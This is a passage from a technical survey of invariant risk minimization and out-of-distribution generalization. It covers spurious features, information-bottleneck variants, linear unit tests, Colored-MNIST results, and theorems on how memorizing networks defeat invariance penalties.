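Requiring smoothness alone would not rule out the construction. A continuous version can replace the jump at the edge of each ball by bringing in the spurious features gradually as the distance from the nearest centre grows from 36 to 41. At most about one training example in 100 million would get a score different from the invariant one, and over 99% of the test points in the worked example would still get the full ERM score. The continuous version's score typically changes by up to about 6.8 per unit of distance, compared with 6 for the ERM score.

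Limiting depth helps only with very shallow networks. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) proves that three-layer networks can easily approximate a function that indicates whether a point lies in a ball, while two-layer networks need width exponential in the dimension to do so accurately for every distribution of inputs. Practical networks have many more than three layers.

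Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, noted that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the training data without further assumptions, but proved that a more restrictive class of models can extrapolate. These models have the form $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each function can be arbitrary but depends only on its own feature or group of features. The distribution of each feature must not shift much, though the joint distribution may, and the features' covariance must be well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is nearly a combination of the others. This is close to the worked example, where moderate shifts in a thousand features add up to a large shift overall. An additive model cannot represent the ball predictor, because whether to use $z_1$ depends on all the other features together. However,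 the result assumes that the model receives the features unmixed, and the pixels of an image do not provide them in that form.

The optimizer is a stronger reason to doubt that training would find the constructed predictor. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent can efficiently learn to recognize a ball, given a suitable architecture and data labeled by whether they lie inside it. In IRM training, no example lies outside the balls, so no gradient pushes the network to build a boundary there. The constructed predictor is also more complicated than the invariant one, because it contains the invariant rule, the ERM rule and a switch between them. A learner that favors simple functions should therefore prefer the invariant predictor. But the ERM rule may be just as simple as the invariant one, so the penalty still has to exclude ERM on the training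 data.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside the training range, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly becomes linear along any line from the origin. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues instead found that outputs moved towards a constant. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and measured how far each test set was from the training data by how well a small classifier could tell the two apart. As this distance grew, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which in classification is the frequency of each label. The signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers, so the networks' fixed bias terms increasingly determined the output.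 Adversarial inputs were an exception.

A network that reverts to a constant is uninformative in a new environment, but it is not confidently wrong like the constructed predictor. However, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data, because their outermost linear pieces never end. It also reports measurements of a network with a smoother activation function diverging in both directions. These results concern inputs moving ever further away, whereas Kang and colleagues studied corrupted images, drawings and similar shifts. Neither setting matches the ball construction, and neither line of work tested networks trained with an invariance penalty.

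### Later answers

Later work avoids the problem by assuming more. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), which Rosenfeld and Ravikumar coauthored, proves that hidden variables with linear causal relations are identifiable through a general nonlinear mixing if the environments come from interventions on those variables. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes to fit a model of how hidden variables generate the input, and then predict the label from its direct causes. Given infinite data and its assumptions about the distribution of the hidden variables, the method recovers these variables up to reordering and a simple transformation. Both approaches constrain the whole process that generates the input, which leaves much less room for a representation that changes its behavior in regions without data.

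Hidden features make the problem much harder than nonlinearity alone does. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) studies nonlinear prediction from directly observed variables. In that setting, under two conditions on the environments, the label's direct causes are the smallest invariant set, and the difficulty of finding them grows only logarithmically with the total number of variables.

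The gap between linear and flexible models persists when environments are drawn at random. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which allows a predictor to output several candidate labels, proves that for linear predictors, a number of training environments proportional to the dimension is enough if the environments share some structure. For general predictors, the relevant VC dimension can be infinite, which suggests that no number of environments gives a uniform guarantee. Dwork and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of environments that nearly matches their upper bound, for collections they built from copies of environments with flipped labels, so a better algorithm could not reduce the number by much for those collections.

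## What if the invariant feature fully determines the label?

The nonlinear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs hundreds of spurious features. A linear model with only two features can also fail if the invariant feature fully determines the label, and adding environments does not help.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) called invariant features *fully informative* if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once one knows those features. In symbols, $Y\perp X\mid\varphi^*(X)$, where $\varphi^*$ extracts the invariant features and $\perp$ means "is independent of". They called the features *partially informative* if the rest of the input adds information in at least one environment. The invariant features in the original Colored-MNIST are partially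 informative, because the colour gives a clue about which labels its makers flipped.

Most datasets that people label by hand are probably fully informative. Someone who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal, so the grass adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known. The exception is an image so blurred that the labeller has to guess from the background. More recent work still uses the distinction. For example, *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) restates it for causal representation learning, and *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) applies it to graphs in which one part causes the label.

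When the invariant features are fully informative, the exact constraint excludes very little. The expected label given the whole input equals the expected label given the invariant features, which is the same in every environment, so a representation that keeps the whole input, background included, satisfies the constraint. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that ERM and IRM then have the same solution in the limit of unlimited data. Toyota and Fukumizu had to exclude this case from their optimality proof for cross-entropy loss.

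### Many perfect classifiers

Ahuja and colleagues illustrated the problem with two features, adapting an example from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The animal feature $x_{inv}$ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, each with probability ½, and the label equals it. The background feature $x_{sp}$ is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. It matches the animal with probability $p^e$, which is above ½ and varies between environments. A linear classifier with weights $w_{inv}$ and $w_{sp}$ predicts "cow" when

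$$w_{inv}x_{inv}+w_{sp}x_{sp}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(w_{inv}+w_{sp}).$$

For a cow on grass, the left side exceeds the right by $\tfrac12(w_{inv}+w_{sp})$, and for a cow on sand, by $\tfrac12(w_{inv}-w_{sp})$. The differences for the two camel cases are the negatives of these. The classifier is therefore right on all four combinations whenever $w_{inv}>|w_{sp}|$.

Weights of $(1,\,0.9)$ pass this test, although they rely on the background almost as much as on the animal. They make no errors in any training environment, so they are optimal in each one and satisfy the exact constraint if the loss counts errors. A new environment with a different $p^e$ contains the same four combinations, so even infinitely many environments would not rule out these weights.

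Relying on the background is harmless as long as test images contain only these four combinations, even if every cow now stands on sand. It can cause errors when the background feature takes new values, such as a meadow greener than any in training. The classifier misclassifies a camel as a cow once $x_{sp}$ reaches about 1.06 with weights $(1,\,0.9)$, or 1.5 with weights $(1,\,0.5)$. It is safe for every background only if $w_{sp}=0$.

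### When no method can succeed

Ahuja and colleagues generalized the example to any number of features. In their model, a hyperplane (a flat boundary) through the space of invariant features determines the label, and noise then flips it with the same probability $q<\tfrac12$ in every environment. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. The best possible error rate is $q$ in every environment.

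They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this error rate if the invariant features in training are bounded and no training examples lie within some margin of the true boundary. Test environments can be any that follow the model, so their invariant features can take values that never occurred in training.

A boundary with a gap around it can tilt slightly without changing any training label. Suppose there are two invariant features, and in training $z_1$ is always at least 1 or at most $-1$, while $z_2$ stays between $-10$ and $10$. One possible rule labels examples by the sign of $z_1$, and another by the sign of $z_1-0.05z_2$. These two scores differ by at most 0.5 in training, so they always have the same sign, and both rules would have generated identical data. At the point $(1,40)$, however, the first score is 1 and the second is $-1$. Whichever rule an algorithm picks,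 the other may be the true one, in which case the algorithm's error rate would be $1-q$ in an environment containing only that point.

Linear regression does not have this problem because its labels are numbers, whereas a classification label gives only the side of the boundary. At the training point $(1,9)$, the two rules above would predict 1 and 0.55, so enough data distinguishes them, and the correct weights also hold far outside the training range. Accordingly, the regression theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not require support overlap, though it does require a number of environments that grows with the dimension.

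The impossibility theorem requires the gap. If the training set contained every intermediate form between a cow and a camel, the data would determine the boundary. The Gaussian features used above to count environments have no gap, so the theorem does not apply to them. But real categories such as cows and camels usually have one.

Support overlap of the invariant features removes the difficulty, because the rules that fit the training data disagree only outside the training range. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, pointed out that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every linear classifier with the lowest error on the pooled training values of the invariant features also has the lowest error at test. In the example, the point $(20,30)$ lies far outside the training range, but every boundary that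 fits the training data puts it on the same side.

### When ERM and IRM succeed or fail together

Now suppose the invariant features do have support overlap and the spurious features are bounded in training. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the result then depends on the spurious features and is the same for ERM and IRM.

- If every combination of invariant and spurious values that occurs at test also occurred in training, both methods succeed. Some of their solutions use spurious features, but this does no harm.
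- If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, both methods fail, and only classifiers with no weight on spurious features succeed.

The second result also follows from the gap. A small enough weight on a bounded spurious feature cannot move any training example across the boundary, so the classifier remains optimal in every training environment. At test time, a large enough value of that feature outweighs the invariant features.

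In an intermediate case, each background and each animal is familiar but their combination is new. If $p^e=1$ in every training environment, cows never stand on sand, and a classifier that uses only the background makes no training errors but misclassifies every cow on sand at test time.

Both objectives fail here in the sense that their optimal solutions include bad classifiers as well as good ones. An optimizer might still find a good one, as gradient descent on logistic loss does in the two-feature example. It tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest distance between the boundary and any training point. For weights of a fixed length, the margin is proportional to $w_{inv}-|w_{sp}|$ and is largest at $w_{sp}=0$. Nagarajan and colleagues noted that this makes the failure of real classifiers on easy tasks hard to explain, and Ahuja and colleagues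 cautioned that the maximum-margin classifier does not solve the problem in general.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that ERM can fail when the input also contains noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input equalled the label, another was a spurious feature, ten times larger, that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

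The maximum-margin solution has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The spurious feature is so large that it needs a weight of only 0.1, whereas the invariant feature needs a weight of 1. The model can then use the noise inputs to fit the 10% of examples that the spurious feature gets wrong. This happened with fewer parameters than examples, so it does not require overparameterization.

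### Adding an information bottleneck

As a remedy, Ahuja and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck principle, which prefers, among the classifiers that predict well, the one that retains the least information about the input. When the representation is a fixed function of the input, the information it retains equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its value is.

In the two-feature example with $p^e=0.9$, a representation that keeps both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Keeping only one feature takes 1 bit, but predicting from the background alone gives the wrong label 10% of the time. The animal alone is therefore the most compressed representation that predicts every label correctly.

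Their method, IB-IRM, minimizes the entropy of the classifier's score subject to two conditions: the average training loss must stay below a threshold, and the exact IRM constraint must hold. IB-ERM drops the IRM constraint. Ahuja and colleagues proved that both methods solve the fully informative case if the spurious features satisfy

$$Z_{sp}=A\,Z_{inv}+W,$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $W$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of the invariant features. The invariant features still need support overlap, but the spurious features do not.

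The proof rewrites the score. With weights $a$ on the invariant features and $b$ on the spurious ones, the score is

$$a\cdot Z_{inv}+b\cdot Z_{sp}=(a+A^\top b)\cdot Z_{inv}+b\cdot W.$$

The term $b\cdot W$ is independent noise, which always raises the entropy of a sum of bounded variables. Removing it does not change any prediction, because the noise averages to zero and a score with the correct sign for every value of the noise also has the correct sign on average. So the solution with the lowest entropy has $b=0$.

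The bottleneck alone would not be enough when the invariant features are partially informative. Suppose the label records whether two fair coin flips differ, except that noise reverses it 25% of the time. A spurious bit copies the label, with an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in the other. The spurious bit predicts better than the two coins and has half their entropy, so the bottleneck favors it. The invariance constraint excludes it because its reliability varies. (As with colour in the original Colored-MNIST, the constraint would let it through if the loss only counted errors, as it does in the classification theorems of Ahuja and colleagues.)

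A third example needs both invariance and the information bottleneck. The label is a noisy copy of an invariant bit, the first spurious bit is a noisy copy of the same invariant bit, and the second spurious bit is a noisy copy of the label. Invariance excludes the second spurious bit. It still permits a representation that keeps the first spurious bit alongside the invariant bit, because the first spurious bit adds no information about the label once the invariant bit is known. The bottleneck removes the first spurious bit because it adds entropy.

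In linear regression with partially informative features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed given enough environments, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. Ahuja and colleagues recommended IB-IRM when it is unclear which setting applies, because it is the only one of the four with a guarantee in both.

Entropy is hard to minimize directly, so in practice they add a variance penalty to the IRMv1 objective:

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)\Big].$$

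Among distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so limiting the variance also limits the entropy. But the two are not interchangeable, because a score that is $+b$ or $-b$ with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit for any nonzero $b$, while its variance is $b^2$.

The variance penalty may therefore work for a different reason. If the scores average to zero, it equals a penalty on the squared score, one of four losses that Puli and colleagues tested. These losses stop rewarding increases in an example's score once it is large enough, so they push all examples towards the same margin, which is the score's distance from zero on the correct side. In the paper's linear task, which has fewer input dimensions than examples, only a classifier that ignores both the spurious feature and the noise can give every example exactly the same margin.

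On Waterbirds, the squared-score penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% without environment labels in training. When Puli and colleagues also withheld group labels from tuning, the penalty still raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7%.

Ahuja and colleagues also proved that, with exponential loss, the penalty speeds up training in the two-feature example. In their illustration, with an average $p^e$ of 0.9, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls to 0.001 under IB-ERM but is still at least 0.09 under ERM after the same training time.

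### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, 2021) designed three linear tasks to test whether invariance methods work on simple problems. Each task has five invariant features, five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment. At test time they shuffle the spurious features across examples, so a model that relies on them loses accuracy. Each task also has a scrambled version, in which a random rotation mixes the features.

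Example 2 is fully informative, while Examples 1 and 3 are partially informative. Example 1 is a regression in which the invariant features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features. Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem. The animal features determine the label but are 100 times smaller than the background features, which match the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three default environments. A classifier that uses the animal features therefore needs very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. In Example 3, the spurious features separate the classes widely but in a different direction in each environment, while the invariant features separate them by a small margin and leave about 1% error.

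In the original tests, only IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to an oracle trained on shuffled spurious features, and only on Example 1. Ahuja and colleagues then added the bottleneck. The table gives their test errors as mean squared error for Example 1 and as the share of wrong labels for the other examples.

| Task | Environments | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
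| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

IRMv1's error on Example 2 is 0.45, the same as that of a classifier that uses only the background. Such a classifier is wrong about 3% of the time in training. Both bottleneck methods solved the task with three environments.

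With six environments, IB-ERM still solved Example 2, but IB-IRM almost always failed. The standard deviation of IB-IRM's error over 50 repetitions was 0.11, which would fit about three runs with no errors and the rest with error rates near 0.46. Tuning is the likely cause. Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method, but IB-IRM has two penalty weights to set, and they chose among the settings using data from the training environments, where the background nearly always predicts the label correctly. They also blamed tuning when IB-IRM fell short in a similar way on an image dataset.

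The result on Example 3 matches the linear-Gaussian model's threshold, under which three environments are too few for five spurious dimensions and six are just enough. With three, the bottleneck does not rule out the misleading combinations that satisfy the constraint. With six, IRMv1's error fell to 0.14, and adding the bottleneck did not clearly help or hurt because the errors varied a lot between runs.

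### Coloured digits with clean and noisy labels

Ahuja, Wang and their coauthors had earlier noted that the original Colored-MNIST, with its flipped labels, may be unlike most human-labelled data. They built a variant with clean labels, in which colour is spuriously correlated with the label only because of how they selected the images. On this variant, neither IRM nor ERM was consistently better.

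The version in the bottleneck experiments has ten classes, one for each digit, and each digit has its own colour. Each image has its digit's colour with probability 1 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, and a random colour otherwise. In the test environment, all colours are random. The table gives test accuracy.

| Labels | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
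| Clean (ten digits) | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| Noisy (original task) | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 70.4% |

With clean labels, the IRMv1 penalty added almost nothing, and the bottleneck closed about 30% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. Nearly all the improvement with noisy labels came from the IRMv1 penalty. IB-ERM's 50.2% accuracy is what a network would get by giving every image the same label, so the variance penalty probably stopped it from using colour without making it use the digit.

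The results with noisy labels depend on tuning with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. With clean labels, the choice of tuning data made little difference. Puli and colleagues gave a reason that fits this pattern. If the invariant feature determines the label, only a model that relies on it can reach the highest accuracy on held-out training data. With noisy labels, the model that relies on colour is more accurate on that data, so tuning selects it.

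IB-ERM also did better than ERM on two sets of more natural images. Its accuracy was 56.4% against 49.8% on wildlife camera photographs, and 31.7% against 22.7% on objects with artificially coloured backgrounds. IB-IRM reached 54.1% and 25.1% on the same two sets. Each figure averages only three or four runs. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reported experiments that support adding the bottleneck to IRM.

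### Where the bottleneck picks the wrong feature

The bottleneck favors features with low entropy, but these need not be the invariant ones. Deng and Jia built a counterexample in which the invariant feature takes the values $-4,-3,-2,2,3$ and $4$ equally often and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$ in one training environment and $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ in the other, and its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 2.58 for the invariant feature, and predicts every training label correctly, so IB-IRM selects it. If its sign is always opposite to the label at test time, the classifier gets every example wrong. A nonlinear representation could keep only the sign of the invariant feature, which also has an entropy of 1 bit, but this would only tie with the spurious feature.

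The counterexample does not contradict the guarantee for IB-IRM, which assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. In the counterexample, the spurious feature depends only on the label and has no noise within an environment. Photographs could easily have a similar structure, since cows appear in many shapes and poses while pasture is mostly green.

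Deng and Jia proved more generally that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck methods fail if a single linear boundary on the spurious features separates the two labels in every training environment and if these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. Separation is easy when there are many spurious features. If each environment contributes one spurious point per label, such a boundary probably exists whenever the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions.

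In one of their synthetic tests, the invariant features had a much larger margin than the spurious ones but also higher entropy. With six environments, the error was 18% for ERM, 37% for IB-IRM and 50% for IB-ERM, so the bottleneck increased the error.

Their own remedy is to ask a person for the missing information. The algorithm first learns a compressed representation with IB-ERM. It then makes two copies of one training input, sets the learned features to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other, and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. A person labels both copies. If the labels are the same, the learned features cannot determine the label, so the algorithm removes them and starts again. This reduced the error to 1% on the test just described.

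The method can work with a single environment and replaces support overlap with Deng and Jia's weaker condition. But it assumes that the features mix linearly and that a person can recognize the altered inputs. A person could probably still recognize a digit after its colour changed, but may not be able to label an image after an extreme change along an arbitrary combination of pixels.

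## What happens to the penalty when a network memorizes its training data?

A large enough network can fit every example in a finite training set, including the mislabelled ones. An invariance penalty computed on those examples is then close to zero whichever features the network uses. Most of the failures above, by contrast, would remain with unlimited data.

### Why the measured penalty reaches zero

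With squared loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is the average of $(f(x)-y)\,f(x)$ over an environment's training examples. If a network outputs every training label exactly, the penalty is zero because $f(x)-y=0$ makes each term zero. The misleading predictor that Kamath and colleagues found also has zero penalty, but because its positive and negative terms cancel.

A network that memorizes its training data also satisfies the exact constraint, which requires the average of $(f(x)-y)\,h(f(x))$ to be zero for every function $h$, because $f(x)-y$ is zero on every training example. The V-REx penalty, which is based on differences in training loss between environments, is zero as well because the loss is zero in every environment. On Colored-MNIST, the memorizing network therefore has an objective of zero at any $\lambda$, while the invariant predictor has an average loss of 0.375.

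Logistic loss can get close to zero but never reaches it. Let $m$ be an example's margin, which is its score multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If the score is multiplied by a number $w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $-m/(1+e^m)$ at $w=1$.

| Margin of every example | Loss | Size of the derivative | Penalty per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
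| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| 10 | $4.5\cdot10^{-5}$ | $4.5\cdot10^{-4}$ | $2\cdot10^{-7}$ |
| 20 | $2\cdot10^{-9}$ | $4\cdot10^{-8}$ | $2\cdot10^{-15}$ |

At a margin of 10, the penalty contributes only 0.002 per environment when its weight $\lambda$ is 10,000. If the network doubles its scores, the contribution is negligible even when $\lambda$ is a million.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that, with finitely many environments and examples, any model with zero training loss solves both exact IRM and IRMv1 on the training data. Adding environments does not help if the network can fit those too.

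The penalty is also small when the network fits its training data closely but not perfectly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the summed training loss is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment, which is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier, is at most $2L\delta$. Here $L$ bounds how fast the derivative changes with the multiplier. With squared loss and outputs near $\pm1$, $L$ is about 1, so a training loss of 0.01 guarantees a penalty of at most about 0.02.

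Lin and colleagues trained ERM networks on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored-MNIST images and measured the variance of the loss across environments without penalizing it. The variance rose while the networks learned colour and fell to zero as they memorized the data. At that point, 60% to 70% of their test predictions still depended on colour. The variance reached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

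Applying a penalty did not prevent this. Training with IRMv1 or V-REx also drove the penalty to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour. The table shows test accuracy for a network with 390 units per layer. The last row is for a network trained without the spurious feature.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
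| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| No spurious feature | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

With 5,000 images there is still enough information to learn the digits, but IRMv1 is barely better than ERM.

### Which predictor training picks

When the penalty is zero, the rest of the training procedure determines which of the predictors that fit the data the network learns. That predictor does not necessarily use spurious features.

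*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) analyzes which linear classifier IRMv1 chooses when the training data are linearly separable. With logistic or exponential loss, as the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) goes to zero, the solution can only approach the maximum-margin classifier. As the weights grow, the training example with the smallest margin dominates both the loss and the invariance penalty, so increasing that margin lowers both. ERM approaches the same classifier under the same conditions, so IRMv1 loses its advantage over ERM.

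The maximum-margin classifier can be a bad choice, as in the linear task of Puli and colleagues. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about when ERM fails in this way. Each input contains an invariant feature, a spurious feature on a larger scale, and many noise values unique to that example. The spurious feature must agree with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. As the training set grows and weight decay shrinks at a suitable rate, ERM reaches perfect training accuracy with or without the noise. Without noise, only the invariant feature can explain the examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, so the classifier comes to rely on the invariant feature alone. With enough noise values, the classifier memorizes those examples and predicts every new example from the spurious feature.

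### When no interpolating rule can succeed

Wald and colleagues proved that in some problems, no method that interpolates can reliably choose the invariant classifier, no matter how it uses the environment labels. Earlier negative results had covered particular methods, such as maximum-margin classification.

Their problem has two training environments and a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In environment $e$, the input is a $d$-dimensional Gaussian vector,

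$$x\sim\mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_{inv}+y\,\theta_e\,\mu_{sp},\ \sigma^2I\big),$$

where $\mu_{inv}$ and $\mu_{sp}$ are perpendicular. The number $\theta_e$, between $-1$ and $1$, sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first environment, which supplies $N_1$ examples, and $\theta_2$ in the second, which supplies $N_2$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has accuracy

$$F\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_{inv}+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_{sp}}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

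in an environment with parameter $\theta$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function. Its robust error is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to $1$, which is the out-of-distribution risk for a loss that counts errors. If $w\cdot\mu_{sp}\ge w\cdot\mu_{inv}$, the robust error is at least ½. Several criteria for invariance, including V-REx and calibration in every environment, reduce to $w\cdot\mu_{sp}=0$ in this model.

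The theorem measures how well a classifier fits the data by its normalized margin, which is the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary, divided by $\sigma\sqrt d$. It counts as interpolating if it puts every example on the correct side with a normalized margin above some $\gamma>0$. Let $N=N_1+N_2$. For any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and any target error $\varepsilon$, with more than 65 examples per environment and $\theta_2$ not too negative, there are values of $d$, $\sigma$ and the lengths of the two mean vectors for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

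1. **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage algorithm, described below, finds a classifier with robust error below $\varepsilon$.
2. **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of $y_ix_i$ over all training examples separates them with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If the directions of $\mu_{inv}$ and $\mu_{sp}$ are random, any learned classifier that separates the data with normalized margin $\gamma$ has robust error of at least ½.

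The third part still allows a classifier that fits the data to be good. The classifier $w=\mu_{inv}$ ignores the spurious direction, and if its error rate is below $1/(100N)$, it labels all the training examples correctly with probability at least 99%. But many other classifiers fit with a similar or larger margin, and no algorithm can reliably tell from the data which one is invariant. The random directions matter because an algorithm that already knew $\mu_{inv}$ could return it.

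High dimension enters the proof in two ways. First, it makes guessing useless. The training examples span at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions, and outside that span the data give no hint of where $\mu_{inv}$ points. Any direction the algorithm adds there overlaps with the unseen part of $\mu_{inv}$ by only about $1/\sqrt d$. The classifier is therefore, for practical purposes, a weighted sum of the training examples:

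$$w=\sum_i\beta_i\,y_i\,x_i.$$

Second, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so the main way to give an example a large margin is to give it a positive weight $\beta_i$. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of these weights over the two environments. Ignoring noise,

$$w\cdot\mu_{inv}\approx\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2(B_1+B_2),\qquad w\cdot\mu_{sp}\approx\lVert\mu_{sp}\rVert^2(B_1+\theta_2B_2).$$

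If $\theta_2=0$, removing the spurious direction requires $B_1=0$, but fitting the first environment's examples makes $B_1$ positive. If $\theta_2$ is negative, the two environments can offset each other, which is why the theorem limits how negative it may be. Wald and colleagues showed that $w\cdot\mu_{sp}/w\cdot\mu_{inv}$ is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{sp}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}}.$$

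The problem must therefore become harder as the required margin shrinks, so no single problem makes every interpolating method fail. With 800 and 100 examples, at the largest margin the theorem covers, $\lVert\mu_{sp}\rVert^2$ must exceed $\lVert\mu_{inv}\rVert^2$ by a factor of $2.5c$, where $c$ is a constant. For a margin 100 times smaller, the factor is about $150c$.

Wald and colleagues required a positive margin because a flexible enough model could make any classifier, even an invariant one, fit its training data perfectly by adding a special case for each example. The first and third parts of the theorem imply that the two-stage algorithm separates its own training data with margin $\gamma$ at most 2% of the time.

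### Imposing the penalty in a small second stage

The two-stage algorithm splits each environment's data in half. The first stage averages $y_ix_i$ over one half of each environment, which gives one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The second stage uses the other halves to choose the coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the final classifier, $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. It picks the coefficients that maximize the average score in the direction of the correct label, subject to the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both environments.

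Each $w_e$ is approximately $\mu_{inv}+\theta_e\mu_{sp}$ plus noise, so the constraint is approximately $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$. With $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=\tfrac12$, one solution is $v_1=-\tfrac12$ and $v_2=1$, which makes $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$ about $\tfrac12\mu_{inv}$. This solution gives the first environment's examples negative weight, but memorizing them would require positive weights.

The invariance constraint works here because two numbers are too few to memorize the held-out examples. The same reasoning applies to Colored-MNIST. Suppose a network that has memorized its training data outputs the colour bit on new images. On new images from the two training environments, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is 0.2 and 0.4. Rescaling the output by 0.8 would make the derivative zero in the first environment, and rescaling by 0.6 would do so in the second, but no single nonzero number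 works for both. For a network that outputs the digit bit, rescaling by 0.5 works in both.

The guarantee requires environment labels, enough data in the smaller environment, a clear difference between the environments' $\theta$ values, and only one spurious direction. With $d_s$ spurious directions, cancelling all of them generally takes $d_s+1$ environments, the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM in the linear model.

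Wald and colleagues simulated the problem with 800 examples at $\theta=1$ and 100 at $\theta=0$. They trained linear models with IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst training environment, and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. In low dimensions, these methods had much better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, all of them reached perfect training accuracy and their robust accuracy approached ERM's. IRMv1 became nearly indistinguishable from ERM. CORAL and MMD did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier, but they still separated the data with a clear margin and were not robust, as the theorem predicts. The two-stage algorithm, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, did not interpolate and stayed robust. Interpolation began above roughly 100 dimensions. The theorem requires at least the order of $N^2$ dimensions, or 810,000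 here, which is probably far more than necessary.

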